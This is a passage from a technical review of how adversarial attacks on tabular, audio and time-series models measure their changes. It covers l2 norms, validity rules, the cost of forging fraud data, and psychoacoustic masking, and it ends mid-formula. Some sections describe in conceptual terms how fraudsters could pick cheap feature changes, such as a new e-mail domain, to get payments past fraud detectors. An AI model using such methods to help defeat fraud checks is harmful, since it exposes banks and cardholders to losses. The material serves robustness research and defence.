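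Neither study presents l2 as a tested measure of what people notice. According to *TabularBench*, nobody has evaluated the proposed measures of imperceptibility for tables against human judgement or compared them with each other. With no clear reason to prefer one, *TabularBench* uses l2 because it is well established. A practical reason for setting some limit was that earlier work with a major bank had shown that manual checks by staff could stop an attack.

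The limit matters less on some datasets than on others. The TabTransformer model classified 23.8 per cent of the loan records correctly under CAA with a limit of 0.25, 7.9 per cent with 0.5 and 2.2 per cent with 1. With a limit of 5, its accuracy rose to 7.1 per cent. As with BIM on MiniBooNE, the rise must come from the attack's search rather than the model. On the internet-traffic data, raising the limit from 0.5 to 5 did not change the accuracy of three of the five models.

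### Robust accuracy with and without the rules

*TabularBench* reports robust accuracy, the share of records that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. The measure covers only one class in each dataset, such as phishing addresses, and the attack alters only records that the model initially classified correctly. If an altered record breaks a validity rule, the software restores the original and counts the record as correctly classified.

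The benchmark ran one attack that takes the rules into account and one that ignores them. These are the results for two datasets, in per cent, for models with no special defence:

| Model | Loans: no attack | Loans: attack ignores rules | Loans: attack follows rules | Phishing: no attack | Phishing: attack ignores rules | Phishing: attack follows rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 7.9 | 93.6 | 82.5 | 8.9 |
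| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 94.4 | 90.1 | 10.8 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.4 | 92.5 | 53.3 | 49.5 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 53.6 | 93.3 | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 0.4 | 93.4 | 29.9 | 11.0 |

On the loan data, the attack that ignores the rules appears to have no effect on any model. An attack without rules has more options than one with rules, so it should fool a model at least as often. Nearly all of its altered records must therefore have broken a rule, and the software then restored the originals, so the result doesn't show that the models resisted the attack.

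The phishing rules are easier to satisfy by accident. The attack that ignores them did almost as well as the one that follows them against VIME and STG, but it still failed on most records against TabTransformer and RLN.

Leaving out the rules can therefore make a model look either weaker or stronger than it is. The model looks weaker if researchers never check the altered records, because they count impossible ones as successful attacks. It looks stronger if they check the records but use an attack that ignores the rules. The benchmark always checks the records, so its figures illustrate only the second error.

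The difference could affect which model a bank chooses. Under the attack that ignores the rules, TabTransformer is the best of the five loan models and STG the worst, though only three percentage points separate them. Under the attack that follows the rules, STG still classifies more than half the records correctly, while TabTransformer gets fewer than one in twelve right.

These figures assume the list of rules is complete. If it lacks a rule that a real lender enforces, the attack can succeed with records the lender would reject, and the model will look weaker than it is in practice. The figures also assume an attacker who knows every rule and has access to the model, but a lender may calculate some features internally and keep the method secret.

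### Domain knowledge in other attacks

*FENCE* (2019), by Alesia Chernikova and Alina Oprea, put domain knowledge into attacks before CAPGD did. It groups related features into families, and when the attack changes the feature with the largest gradient, it also updates the features that depend on it. On the loan form, it would lower the amount and recalculate the payment in the same step, whereas CAPGD makes the change and then repairs the record. FENCE was designed for relationships between features, although Simonetto and colleagues call CPGD and MOEVA the only published attacks that support them. Simonetto and colleagues also use internet-traffic data from Chernikova and Oprea.

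In *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020), Yael Mathov and colleagues instead convert a record's numbers and categories into a continuous code, search for a change there and then convert the result back to valid values. Their constraints also draw on the distribution of the data, much like the later autoencoder attack. According to Simonetto and colleagues' comparison, the method handles categories and whole numbers but not explicit relationships between features, so it would not guarantee that the payment matched the formula exactly.

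*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review of 53 papers that proposed 61 attacks on tabular models. Of the 19 gradient-based attacks it covers, 13 adapt methods from image research, which helps explain why tabular studies so often use the same norms as image studies.

The review argues that lp norms in tables "measure only numerical proximity". In its example, a loan applicant's employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one feature changes, so l0 is 1, but the applicant is now a greater risk and a lender would probably be right to refuse the loan. If the correct answer changes along with the record, the model's new answer isn't an error, and the record isn't an adversarial example.

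Dyrmishi and colleagues also distinguish feasibility from plausibility. A feasible record obeys the rules of its domain, while a plausible one also looks realistic to a person or an expert, who might question an income that doesn't fit the applicant's job or expenses. Judging by titles and abstracts, 23 of the 53 papers focus on feasibility and only one, Ballet and colleagues' paper on LowProFool, focuses on plausibility. That paper used a correlation in place of expert judgment. Other papers may discuss plausibility without focusing on it, but researchers seem to have worked far more on avoiding impossible records than on finding out which possible ones look suspicious.

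### Attacks on tabular foundation models

Researchers have since used the same rules and attacks on tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. Developers train these models on many artificial tables. A bank can then give the model past loans with their outcomes, known as the context, and use it to classify a new application without further training.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) used CAPGD and CAA to attack two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. They set the distance limit at 0.5, as in *TabularBench*, and used that benchmark's loan, phishing and intensive-care datasets with their validity rules. They assumed the attacker could see both the model and the context.

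Under CAA, robust accuracy on the loan data was 8.5 per cent for TabPFNv2 and 10.2 per cent for TabICL, compared with 52.6 per cent for STG. The two lower scores are poor but not unusual, since four of the five conventional models in the table above scored 7.9 per cent or less. Djilani and colleagues also tried replacing part of the context with altered records, which raised robust accuracy on the loan data from 9.9 to 41.2 per cent in one test. The objections to a budget of 0.5 apply here too, although the researchers describe the changes as small.

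The foundation models also make it easier to attack other models. An attacker who can't see a bank's own model can use a foundation model as a substitute, with relatively little data and no training. Attacks developed on the foundation models also fooled conventional models.

Some tests of these models don't measure distance. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model, under eight kinds of tampering, such as added noise and poisoned data. It groups the results by kind of tampering rather than by how far each record moved. TabPFN had the higher average score in all eight cases, although in one the difference was too uncertain to count as a lead. This comparison helps assess the models' reliability, but not whether anyone would notice an altered record.

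### Who writes the rules?

Writing validity rules takes a domain expert, whom researchers didn't need when they used only norms. Someone has to know that the payment can be calculated from the other three columns, that a packet on the network can't exceed 1,500 bytes, and which features a borrower can falsify.

Requiring validity rules also limits which data researchers can use. *TabularBench* includes five datasets, found after an extensive search for public, real-world data with two classes and with relationships that could be stated or inferred from the feature definitions. The paper gives nine relationship rules for the loan data in one place and ten in another, so even these rules aren't entirely settled.

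A list also covers only the contradictions its writers thought of. The 20-year-old applicant who has lived at the same address for 260 months passes every range check. To exclude that record, someone has to add a rule that months at an address can't exceed twelve times the applicant's age. The rule is obvious once someone has seen the contradiction, but a form with 28 features has 378 pairs to check, and the payment rule involves four features.

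### Rules learned from the data

Software can search for rules instead. The review describes an attack by Sheatsley and colleagues that combines PGD with a solver, a program that adjusts each altered record so that it satisfies rules learned from the data. CaFA, a 2024 attack, does something similar with denial constraints, which are database rules that forbid certain combinations of values. Both attacks also try to change few features, so they combine learned rules with an l0 limit.

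A denial constraint could catch the COMPAS contradiction between age and age group. Some constraints compare two records. In the loan data, software might find that when two loans have the same rate and term, the larger loan never has the smaller payment. If the data include a loan of 9,000 at 12 per cent over 36 months with a payment of 299, this constraint rules out a payment of 252 on a loan of 10,000 with the same terms.

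Such a rule is much weaker than the formula. If the nearest comparable loans are for 9,000 and 11,000, it allows any payment between 299 and 365, although only 332 is correct. The rule excludes nothing if no other borrower has the same rate. The regression models that Itzhakev and colleagues used to predict dependent features would narrow the range, but they would still only estimate a payment that the lender knows exactly.

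Learned rules can also be false. If nobody under 55 in a small dataset is retired, the software may infer a rule that nobody under 55 can be. A check based on that rule would reject an honest applicant who retired at 50, and an attack limited by it would miss a false entry that an officer might accept. Data errors can also hide true rules. Unless the software allows a few exceptions, a single mistyped age can prevent it from finding a rule that holds for every genuine record.

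The number of rules is another obstacle. Djilani and colleagues decided against using CaFA in their study because their three datasets had too many rules for its mining method to be practical. They used rules that people had already written instead.

Learned rules may be more useful as a draft for an expert to correct. A loan officer could quickly reject the rule about retirement. The officer might also recognise the comparison between large and small loans as a sign that the payment follows a formula, but would still have to supply the formula.

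## Fraud detection: what staff check and what a change costs

A fraudster can obey every validity rule and still fail to get paid if an investigator stops the payment. At many companies, a fraud model gives each transaction a risk score, and staff inspect the risky ones. Because the attacker wants to get paid, a distance between the original and altered records is informative only if it reflects something that affects the payment. Researchers have proposed measuring either how much the attacker alters the fields that staff check or how much money the alterations cost.

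### A norm built on what operators check

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, adapted three attacks designed for images to fraud detection at Sony. Like Ballet and colleagues, they use a weighted norm. But where a correlation gives each field a single importance, they ask separately whether staff check the field and how much it matters to the model. The answers determine the field's weight:

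weight = α × h + β × [(1 − h) × (1 − v) + h × v]

Here h is 1 if staff check the field and 0 if they don't, v is the field's importance to the model on a scale from 0 to 1, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1. For fields at the two ends of the importance scale, the weights are:

| | Staff check the field | Staff ignore the field |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on it (v = 1) | α + β | 0 |
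| The model ignores it (v = 0) | α | β |

The attack therefore tends to change fields that influence the model but that nobody checks. Cartella and colleagues use the β in the bottom right corner to penalise changes to fields that neither staff nor the model use, because such changes don't help the attack, not because anyone would notice them. A high value can therefore mean either that a change is conspicuous or that it doesn't help the attack.

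The zero in the top right corner means that any change to such a field, however large, has a measured size of zero. Small nonzero weights also make large changes measure as small. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, staff check income, which has an importance of 0.6, and nobody checks the months at the address, which have an importance of 0.8. The weights are then 0.8 for income and 0.1 for months at the address. On the loan form used earlier, adding 10,000 to income and adding 160 months at the address both have a size of 0.04. Even an operator who never checks addresses might notice an extra 13 years.

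Cartella and colleagues also apply immutability and type rules. After each step, the software restores any field the applicant can't edit, such as the lender's record of their total past borrowing, and corrects impossible entries.

### Aiming at the right threshold

Fraud is rare. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on financial models, uses one set of card payments in which only 0.17 per cent are fraudulent. A model trained on such data gives nearly every transaction a low risk score, so companies flag transactions at a threshold far below 0.5.

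Standard attack software is built for a decision threshold of 0.5. Cartella and colleagues used a threshold of 0.192 in their main experiment, and the unmodified attacks never succeeded because they stopped as soon as the score fell below 0.5. One of the three attacks, ZOO, which estimates the gradient by querying the model, also needed a new loss. Its original loss compares the probabilities of fraud and non-fraud, so it is already zero for an application with a risk score of 0.275, although the model still rejects that application. Cartella and colleagues replaced this loss with the risk score minus the threshold, here 0.083, which reaches zero only when the model accepts the application.

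The experiment used the German Credit dataset, which contains no fraud. Cartella and colleagues treated its 300 bad credit risks as fraudulent applications and its 700 good ones as genuine, so the data were also much less imbalanced than real card payments. They trained an XGBoost model and set the threshold to catch as many bad risks as possible while keeping the number of false alarms tolerable. On the 300 test applications, the model caught 82 of about 90 bad risks, but only 42.5 per cent of the applications it flagged were bad, so it must have flagged about 193, nearly two thirds of the total.

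### Fewer checked fields, by the researchers' own list

With the correct threshold, all three attacks succeeded on every application. Without the corrections to impossible entries, however, 87 per cent of the values produced by HopSkipJump were unrealistic, as were 48 per cent of those from the Boundary attack and 1.6 per cent of those from ZOO. Once the corrections were in place, Cartella and colleagues counted how many checked fields each attack altered across all the applications:

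| Attack | Ordinary norm | Custom norm | Custom norm and fixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 |

The custom norm reduced the Boundary attack's count by 64 per cent and the other two by 16 per cent. (Cartella and colleagues' conference slides print these percentages beside the counts in the last column, where the reductions are actually 61, 25 and 4 per cent.)

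The choice of attack mattered more than the norm. When the attacks ran on all 82 applications that the model caught, ZOO with an ordinary norm altered 1.9 checked fields per application, while the Boundary attack altered 7.2 with an ordinary norm and 2.6 with the custom one. This is probably because ZOO starts from the original record, while the Boundary attack starts from a different record that the model already accepts and has to undo many differences as it moves towards the original.

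Cartella and colleagues assumed, without a list from anyone at a bank, that investigators would mainly check ten of the 20 features. They name two of the ten, the loan's purpose and amount. They also assumed that applicants couldn't edit four other features, including age and credit history. As with LowProFool, the results therefore measure what the attack was built to minimise, which here is changes to the ten fields assumed to be checked.

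In one published example, ZOO got an application accepted by changing a single field, which lowered its risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. Cartella and colleagues call such examples highly imperceptible. In the dataset's codes, the field changed from a checking account with less than 200 Deutschmarks in it to no checking account. If the account was with the lender, staff could discover the lie by checking the lender's own records.

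### Does anyone look at the transaction?

Cartella and colleagues also attacked a real fraud detection system, which they don't identify. They used a substitute model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and automatically accepted six of the 44, or 13.6 per cent. With so few submissions, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 27 per cent.

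The system sends only risky cases to staff, so no one saw the six accepted transactions. It therefore made no difference whether their altered fields were ones that operators usually check.

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) argue in *FRAUD-RLA* that "imperceptibility should not be part of the attackers' goal" in card fraud, because investigators see only a few suspicious transactions and an attack that gets past the automatic checks has already succeeded. Zeng and colleagues also consider it too expensive for people to review every transaction.

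Card fraud may have no original record from which to measure a distance, because a fraudster with a stolen card creates a new payment and freely chooses its amount and merchant. FRAUD-RLA chooses these values with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Its objective contains no norm. The reward is 1 when the fraud detection system accepts a payment and 0 when it blocks one.

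The model's input also includes features that the fraudster never enters. Banks usually combine several transactions to describe a customer's habits (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, 2023). If one input is the ratio of a payment to the customer's average, a payment of 200 gives 4 for a cardholder who averages 50 and 0.5 for one who averages 400. The same entry on the payment form can therefore produce very different changes in the model's input, and the norm measures those changes.

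### Prices instead of distances

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, make a broader case against imperceptibility. They argue that it is ill-defined for tables, because nobody can say whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. It can also be irrelevant, since a fraudster who raises a payment from $200 to $2,000 still profits from this obvious change if nobody stops it.

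They propose measuring what a change costs the attacker. The cost function c(x, x′) gives the price of turning record x into record x′, and it is zero only if nothing has changed. An attacker with a budget ε looks for a record that fools the model and costs no more than ε. In their experiments, they calculate the total cost by adding up a price for each altered feature.

One of their datasets, IEEECIS, contains online card payments. They estimate that a fraudster can change the device type for $0.10 with suitable software and the e-mail domain for $0.20 by registering a new address. Changing the type of card requires another stolen card, which cost about $20 on darknet markets. With one-hot encoding, these changes compare as follows:

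| Change | Features changed | l2 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device type | 1 | 1.41 | $0.10 |
| E-mail domain | 1 | 1.41 | $0.20 |
| Card type | 1 | 1.41 | $20.00 |
| Device type and e-mail domain | 2 | 2.00 | $0.30 |

Changing the e-mail domain and changing the card type have the same l2 size, but changing the card type costs a hundred times as much. Changing both the device and the e-mail domain is larger than changing the card type under l0, l1 and l2, yet it costs less than a sixtieth as much.

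A price alone doesn't determine whether an attack is worthwhile, so Kireev and colleagues also define its utility, or profit:

utility = gain − cost

An attacker's gain from a card payment is the transaction amount. Spending $20 on a different card makes sense for a $2,000 payment but loses $5 on a $15 payment. An attacker who wants a profit of at least τ (tau) can spend up to the gain minus τ. The budget therefore varies by transaction, whereas a norm with a fixed ε gives every record the same budget.

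### Searching for a cheap way past the model

Kireev and colleagues treat the attack as a search through a network of records. Two records are neighbours if they differ in one feature, and the link between them is weighted by the cost of that change. Numerical features can take only values on a grid, so each record has a finite number of neighbours, but the search can miss a cheaper value between two grid points.

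Best-first search keeps a list of candidate records, examines the most promising one, and adds its neighbours to the list. Kireev and colleagues chose a version that keeps only one candidate at a time. At each step, it makes the change that moves the model's score furthest towards acceptance for each dollar spent.

Suppose a model gives a payment a fraud score of 0.80 and blocks anything above 0.50. A new device type would lower the score by 0.05 (0.5 per dollar), a new e-mail domain by 0.20 (1 per dollar) and a new card type by 0.40 (0.02 per dollar), and the effects add up. The search changes the e-mail domain first, which brings the score to 0.60, and then the device type, which brings it to 0.55. It still has to change the card type, which brings the total cost to $20.30, although changing only the card type would have been enough and would have cost $20.

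The search can therefore find a change that costs more than necessary, but usually not by much. Kireev and colleagues compared it with uniform-cost search, which examines records in order of cost and so finds the cheapest successful change on the grid. Half of the attacks cost no more than this minimum. On average they cost 1.8 times the minimum, and a few cost over a hundred times as much.

The price list leaves out the search itself, which may require the model's score for thousands of records. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a card fraudster can't test changes privately, because the bank evaluates every attempt as a real transaction and may block the card. An attacker who had to replace several cards during the search would spend far more than the 30 cents that the final changes cost.

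### Nearly half the payments for 30 cents

The experiments covered three datasets:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records | What the attacker can change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | Whether an account is automated | About 3,400 | Likes, retweets and other account activity | Number of followers |
| IEEECIS | Whether a card payment is fraudulent | About 600,000 | Device type, e-mail domain, card type | Amount of the payment |
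| HomeCredit | Whether a borrower will default | About 300,000 | 28 of 33 features | Amount of the loan |

On IEEECIS, attacks with a budget of $10 fooled the models on 45 per cent of the payments attacked, averaged over logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet. A card costs more than $10, so these attacks can only have changed the device type, the e-mail domain or both, for at most $0.30. A budget of $30, which pays for all three changes, raised the success rate to 57 per cent. TabNet was the most vulnerable, with a success rate near 100 per cent and an average profit of about $125 per attack.

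The l2 limit of 0.5 in *TabularBench* would have excluded all these attacks, since each switches a category. A company that tested its model only within that limit would have missed the cheapest attacks.

The profits on the other two datasets depend on questionable assumptions. On TwitterBot, the attack succeeded on 80 per cent of accounts with a budget of $1,000, but on only 22 per cent when the cost couldn't exceed the gain. To calculate the second figure, Kireev and colleagues subtract a cost in dollars from a gain in followers, which treats each follower as worth one dollar. On HomeCredit, they report average profits of $400,000 to $600,000 because they count the whole loan as gain. That is reasonable for a fraudster who disappears with the money, but not for an applicant who exaggerates their income and then repays the loan.

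### A budget in dollars as a weighted norm

Kireev and colleagues use the same prices to defend a model. In adversarial training, the software alters the training records to fool the model and then trains the model to classify them correctly. Their search is too slow to repeat for thousands of records, so for training they replace the price list with a formula that a gradient attack can use:

cost = sum over categorical features of (cheapest change × half the l1 change in the one-hot columns) + sum over numerical features of (price per unit × size of the change)

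This cost is a weighted l1 norm with prices as the weights, except that raising a number can have a different price from lowering it. Each e-mail column has a weight of 0.10, half the price of a new domain, because switching domains changes two columns by 1 each and so costs $0.10 + $0.10 = $0.20. Each card-type column has a weight of 10.

LowProFool's weights come from correlations, so they have no natural unit. Using prices as weights supplies a unit and removes the dependence on scaling. If a researcher records income in thousands of dollars instead of single dollars, the price per unit becomes a thousand times as high and the cost of a given change stays the same.

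The formula also allows changes that no attacker could make, so the model is trained against some impossible attacks. For example, with a budget of $10, the formula allows a card that is half credit and half debit, even though $10 isn't enough for a new card.

Fixed weights cannot represent every price. HomeCredit includes credit scores from outside agencies, which Kireev and colleagues assume a borrower can raise by paying someone with a perfect score of 1 to share their credit. Each deal costs $10,000 and halves the borrower's distance from 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 and going from 0.9 to 0.95 each take one deal, although the second change is a fifth as large. The number of deals needed to go from x to x′ is log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′)). The researchers can use a fixed weight again after replacing each score with the logarithm of its distance from 1.

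Training against attackers with a fixed budget protected the models from attackers who spent no more than that budget. On IEEECIS, training against a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that it was better to remove every feature a fraudster can change. On HomeCredit, fixed-budget training did little against attackers who adjusted their spending to the size of the loan. Training with a separate budget for each loan worked better. When it covered only attacks that would earn at least $1 million, it cut their success rate by 40 per cent without reducing accuracy.

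TwitterBot needed no budget, because the model was almost as accurate without the features that an attacker could buy (77.3 per cent) as with them (77.5 per cent).

### Who sets the prices?

Prices, like validity rules, must come from an expert, in this case someone who knows the fraudsters' market. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that a defender may not know an attacker's capabilities, and suggest using a lower bound on the prices, since a model that withstands attackers who pay low prices also withstands those who pay higher ones. But if the bound is too low, every change looks affordable, and training sacrifices accuracy to prevent attacks that nobody would attempt.

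Kireev and colleagues say their HomeCredit prices are illustrative. A false degree costs $1,000, a change of occupation $100 and each extra dollar of income $1. At those prices, the applicant who adds 20,000 to their income on the loan form has to spend $20,000, as much as the extra income itself. A forged payslip would presumably be far cheaper. Kireev and colleagues would count the change as an attack even if the extra income were real and made the borrower a good risk, because they don't require the correct answer to stay the same.

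*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) also assigns costs to changes, but bases them on time. Its data describe 11,055 websites by 30 features, each marked as suspicious (−1), neutral (0) or legitimate (1). A step that takes a phishing gang no more than a day costs 1 unit, and one that takes several weeks costs 4. Changing a feature from suspicious to legitimate always has an l2 size of 2, but it costs 2 units for the layout of a web address and 8 for the age of the domain.

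For all four models tested, the median cost of the cheapest successful attack was 2 units, and three cheap features accounted for 82 to 96 per cent of the changes. Switching models can't help much if a single cheap change can disguise most phishing sites. Allagan and colleagues argue that the order of the prices matters more than their exact values. Doubling every price doubles the median cost but doesn't change which features the attacker chooses.

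Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, agree that effort matters but object that somebody has to set prices by hand for every new subject. Their attack, which also learns validity rules from the data, uses norms as an automatic substitute. It uses an linf limit to keep each numerical change within one thirtieth of that feature's range, and then changes as few features as it can. On the loan form, this allows an extra 6,667 of income, two years of age or 13 months at the address. The linf limit doesn't apply to categories, so a new e-mail domain and a new card type each count as one changed feature, although their prices differ a hundredfold.

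Zeng and colleagues also kept a norm in *FraudBench*, with an linf budget of 0.1 on standardised features. They describe it as a stress test, not a model of what an attack costs, and call for budgets based on money and profit. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses linf budgets on network traffic, with the similar caveat that its successful changes may not correspond to traffic anyone could send.

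The *FraudBench* results depended heavily on which fields the attacker could edit. On IEEE-CIS, the same card data that Kireev and colleagues used, an average of 93.7 altered payments fooled a neural network and obeyed the rules. When Zeng and colleagues restricted the attack to fields that a fraudster controls, the number fell to 4.3 with the same distance limit of 0.1. Neither figure includes payments with a changed card type, because that change would exceed the limit.

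### When a reviewer still matters

How much imperceptibility matters depends on which cases staff review. If they see only what the model flags, an attack that fools the model also avoids the staff. If a loan officer reads applications that the model has already approved, the applicant has to deceive both. LendingClub's random checks fall between these two cases, since even an application that looks safe may be checked. Cartella and colleagues' norm is relevant to the last two cases, provided that the list of checked fields comes from the staff who check them.

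Kireev and colleagues' framework can include review as well. They suggest reducing the gain to reflect the risk of detection. If q is the probability that a reviewer stops the payment, the expected profit is:

(1 − q) × gain − cost

Suppose a fraudster wants to make a $200 payment and could fool the model with either a new e-mail domain, which costs $0.20, or a new card type, which costs $20. If a reviewer would stop the payment 30 per cent of the time with the new domain and 5 per cent of the time with the new card, the expected profits are $139.80 and $170, so the card is the better choice despite its higher cost. The fraudster can look up the price of a card, but can't get the reviewer's 30 and 5 per cent from a price list or an l2 distance. Estimating them would require testing reviewers in the way proposed for loan officers.

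## Audio and time series: norms on signals with one unit

Researchers have tested listeners and clinicians in much this way, with altered sound recordings and heart traces. A norm has a clearer meaning for these signals than for a table because all the values in a signal have the same unit, so there is no need to convert between, for example, dollars of income and years of age. A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that give the height of the sound wave at successive instants. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used speech with 16,000 samples a second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767.

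The lp norms also don't measure how the change to one sample relates to the changes to its neighbours. Suppose an attacker raises 100 consecutive samples by 10 each, or alternately raises and lowers them by 10. Both changes have an l0 of 100, an l2 of 100 and an linf of 10. The first shifts that stretch of the wave upward, while the second adds a brief high-pitched tone.

### The largest change in decibels

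Carlini and Wagner altered recordings so that DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text system, transcribed any phrase they chose. Like many image researchers, they measured the largest change, but they expressed it in decibels (dB) relative to the loudest sample of the recording:

- dB(x) = 20 × log₁₀(largest |xᵢ|)
- distortion = dB(δ) − dB(x)

If the recording peaks at 10,000 and no sample moves by more than 100, the distortion is 40 − 80 = −40 dB. In a quieter recording that peaks at 1,000, the same change measures −20 dB, because the ratio of the largest change to the peak is ten times higher and each factor of ten adds 20 dB. The decibel scale therefore accounts for the recording's loudness, which a plain linf limit does not. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences, calls an linf of 500 "fairly perceptible". That is −36 dB if the recording uses the full range, but −20 dB if it peaks at 5,000.

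The attack succeeded on all 100 recordings, with ten target phrases for each. The average distortion was −31 dB, or about 2.8 per cent of the recording's peak, and 95 per cent of the results lay between −15 and −45 dB. Carlini and Wagner compared −31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room. An improved version reached −38 dB, but it was guaranteed to work only against a simpler method of turning the model's output into text. Hiding a phrase in classical music required a distortion of −20 dB. They conceded that the measure might be imperfect, but argued that people would not hear a small enough perturbation.

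A single figure for the whole recording can understate how loud a change is in a quiet passage. Suppose the recording that peaks at 10,000 contains a pause in which the samples stay within 20 of zero. A perturbation of 100 throughout still measures −40 dB, but during the pause it is five times as large as the recording, or +14 dB.

### Hiding a sound behind a louder one

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, report that people could hear the 2018 perturbations. An linf limit tends to spread a little noise evenly over the recording, including the places where nothing covers it. They replaced the norm with psychoacoustic masking, the effect by which a loud sound makes a quieter one inaudible if the two are close in frequency or time. Their version uses frequency and works as follows:

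1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples and calculate how loud each window is at each frequency.
2. Find the loud peaks that can mask other sounds.
3. Estimate how loud an added sound could be at each frequency before a person would hear it, taking into account the quietest sound people can hear in silence. This is the masking threshold, θ.
4. Penalise the perturbation wherever its loudness p exceeds the threshold. The penalty is the average of max(p − θ, 0) over all frequencies.

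Suppose the threshold is 50 dB during a loud vowel and 10 dB during a pause. A 30 dB perturbation then adds nothing to the penalty during the vowel but adds 20 during the pause. The attacker calculates the threshold from the original recording, and it acts as a separate limit for each frequency and moment.

The attack still starts with a norm, because it was hard for the search to push a large perturbation below the threshold. The first stage finds a perturbation that fools the model within an linf limit, and the second removes that limit and reduces the masking penalty. The attack made Lingvo, a more modern speech recogniser, produce the chosen sentence every time.

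### What listeners heard

Lea Schönherr and colleagues published the first attack to use masking a year earlier, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018). Listeners transcribed altered recordings and rated the sound quality of different versions. Masking greatly improved the ratings, but a recording can sound better and still be audibly altered. A similar rating test confirmed that a later defence, *Dompteur* (2021), forced attackers to make audible changes.

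Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* that people could still detect the masked attacks of 2018 and 2019. They therefore lowered every threshold by 12 dB, which cuts the permitted amplitude to a quarter. They also added masking over time. In their model, a loud sound can cover quieter ones up to 20 milliseconds before it and 100 milliseconds after it. They attacked models that remove background noise from speech, and turned the models' output into gibberish.

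Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers took an ABX test to see whether they could hear the hidden noise. In each trial, they heard two different clips, A and B, and decided which one a third clip, X, matched. They were right 59 per cent of the time across 12 pairs of five-second clips, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Assuming they guessed whenever they couldn't hear the difference, they heard it in about 18 per cent of trials.

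Schwarzer and colleagues found that a score of 59 per cent was not significantly above chance. Their test accounted for everyone hearing the same clips; with 180 fully independent judgements, the same score would have been significant. Results also varied considerably between participants, so the noise was probably audible to some of them. However, the participants were professionals who could compare the clips directly.

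The researchers also compared masking with ordinary norms on one speech sample. They loosened the l2 and linf limits until the attack did as much damage as the masked version. These looser limits allowed louder and more audible noise.

*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested distance measures more directly by asking 200 volunteers to compare original music clips with altered ones, using 18,000 pairs. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the recording with that of the perturbation, so it is in effect a relative l2 norm. Its rank correlation with the listeners' similarity ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When listeners instead chose the more similar of two altered clips, it was 0.26. On this second task, PEMO-Q, an established model of hearing, reached 0.31, and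 a neural network trained for the study reached 0.65.

These correlations may understate how well the ratio works within a single type of attack, because listeners may judge equal amounts of different alterations very differently. The alterations included added noise, pitch shifts of up to five semitones and speed changes of up to 20 per cent. The team also generated them at random instead of searching for ones that fooled a model. Still, the experiment provides some evidence about the link between such measures and human hearing, which *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) described as unknown.

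Recent work limits audio perturbations with norms, masking, or both. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) uses an linf limit to keep added sound "effectively undetectable" to listeners. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) combines masking with an l2 budget, but lets the perturbation exceed the masking threshold by up to 40 dB, or a hundred times the amplitude. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) applies frequency masking to noise that protects recordings from unwanted speech synthesis. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) uses masking to make changes it describes as imperceptible in theory, and plays the altered audio through a portable speaker.

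### A late spike and a missing spike

Sample-by-sample comparison has other problems that masking doesn't solve. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that delaying speech by a few milliseconds produces a very large squared error but hardly affects how well people understand it. For example, a steady 250 hertz tone repeats every 4 milliseconds, so a delay of 2 milliseconds puts each peak where there was a trough. The perturbation is then twice as large as the tone, or +6 dB on Carlini and Wagner's scale.

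The same thing happens with time series, such as readings from a motion sensor. Here a short signal contains one spike:

| | Values | l2 from original | Dynamic time warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | | |
| Spike one step later | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Spike missing | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

By Euclidean distance, removing the spike is a smaller change than delaying it by one step. Dynamic time warping reverses this ranking because it can stretch time, matching one point in one signal with several in the other, as long as the matches never go backwards. In the example, the original's second zero matches both the second and third zeros of the delayed signal. The two spikes then match each other, and the original's last two zeros both match the delayed signal's final zero. Every matched pair is equal, so the total distance is 0.

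To find the cheapest matching, software fills in a table. The entry for point i of one signal and point j of the other is:

C(i, j) = d(xᵢ, zⱼ) + the smallest of C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1) and C(i−1, j−1)

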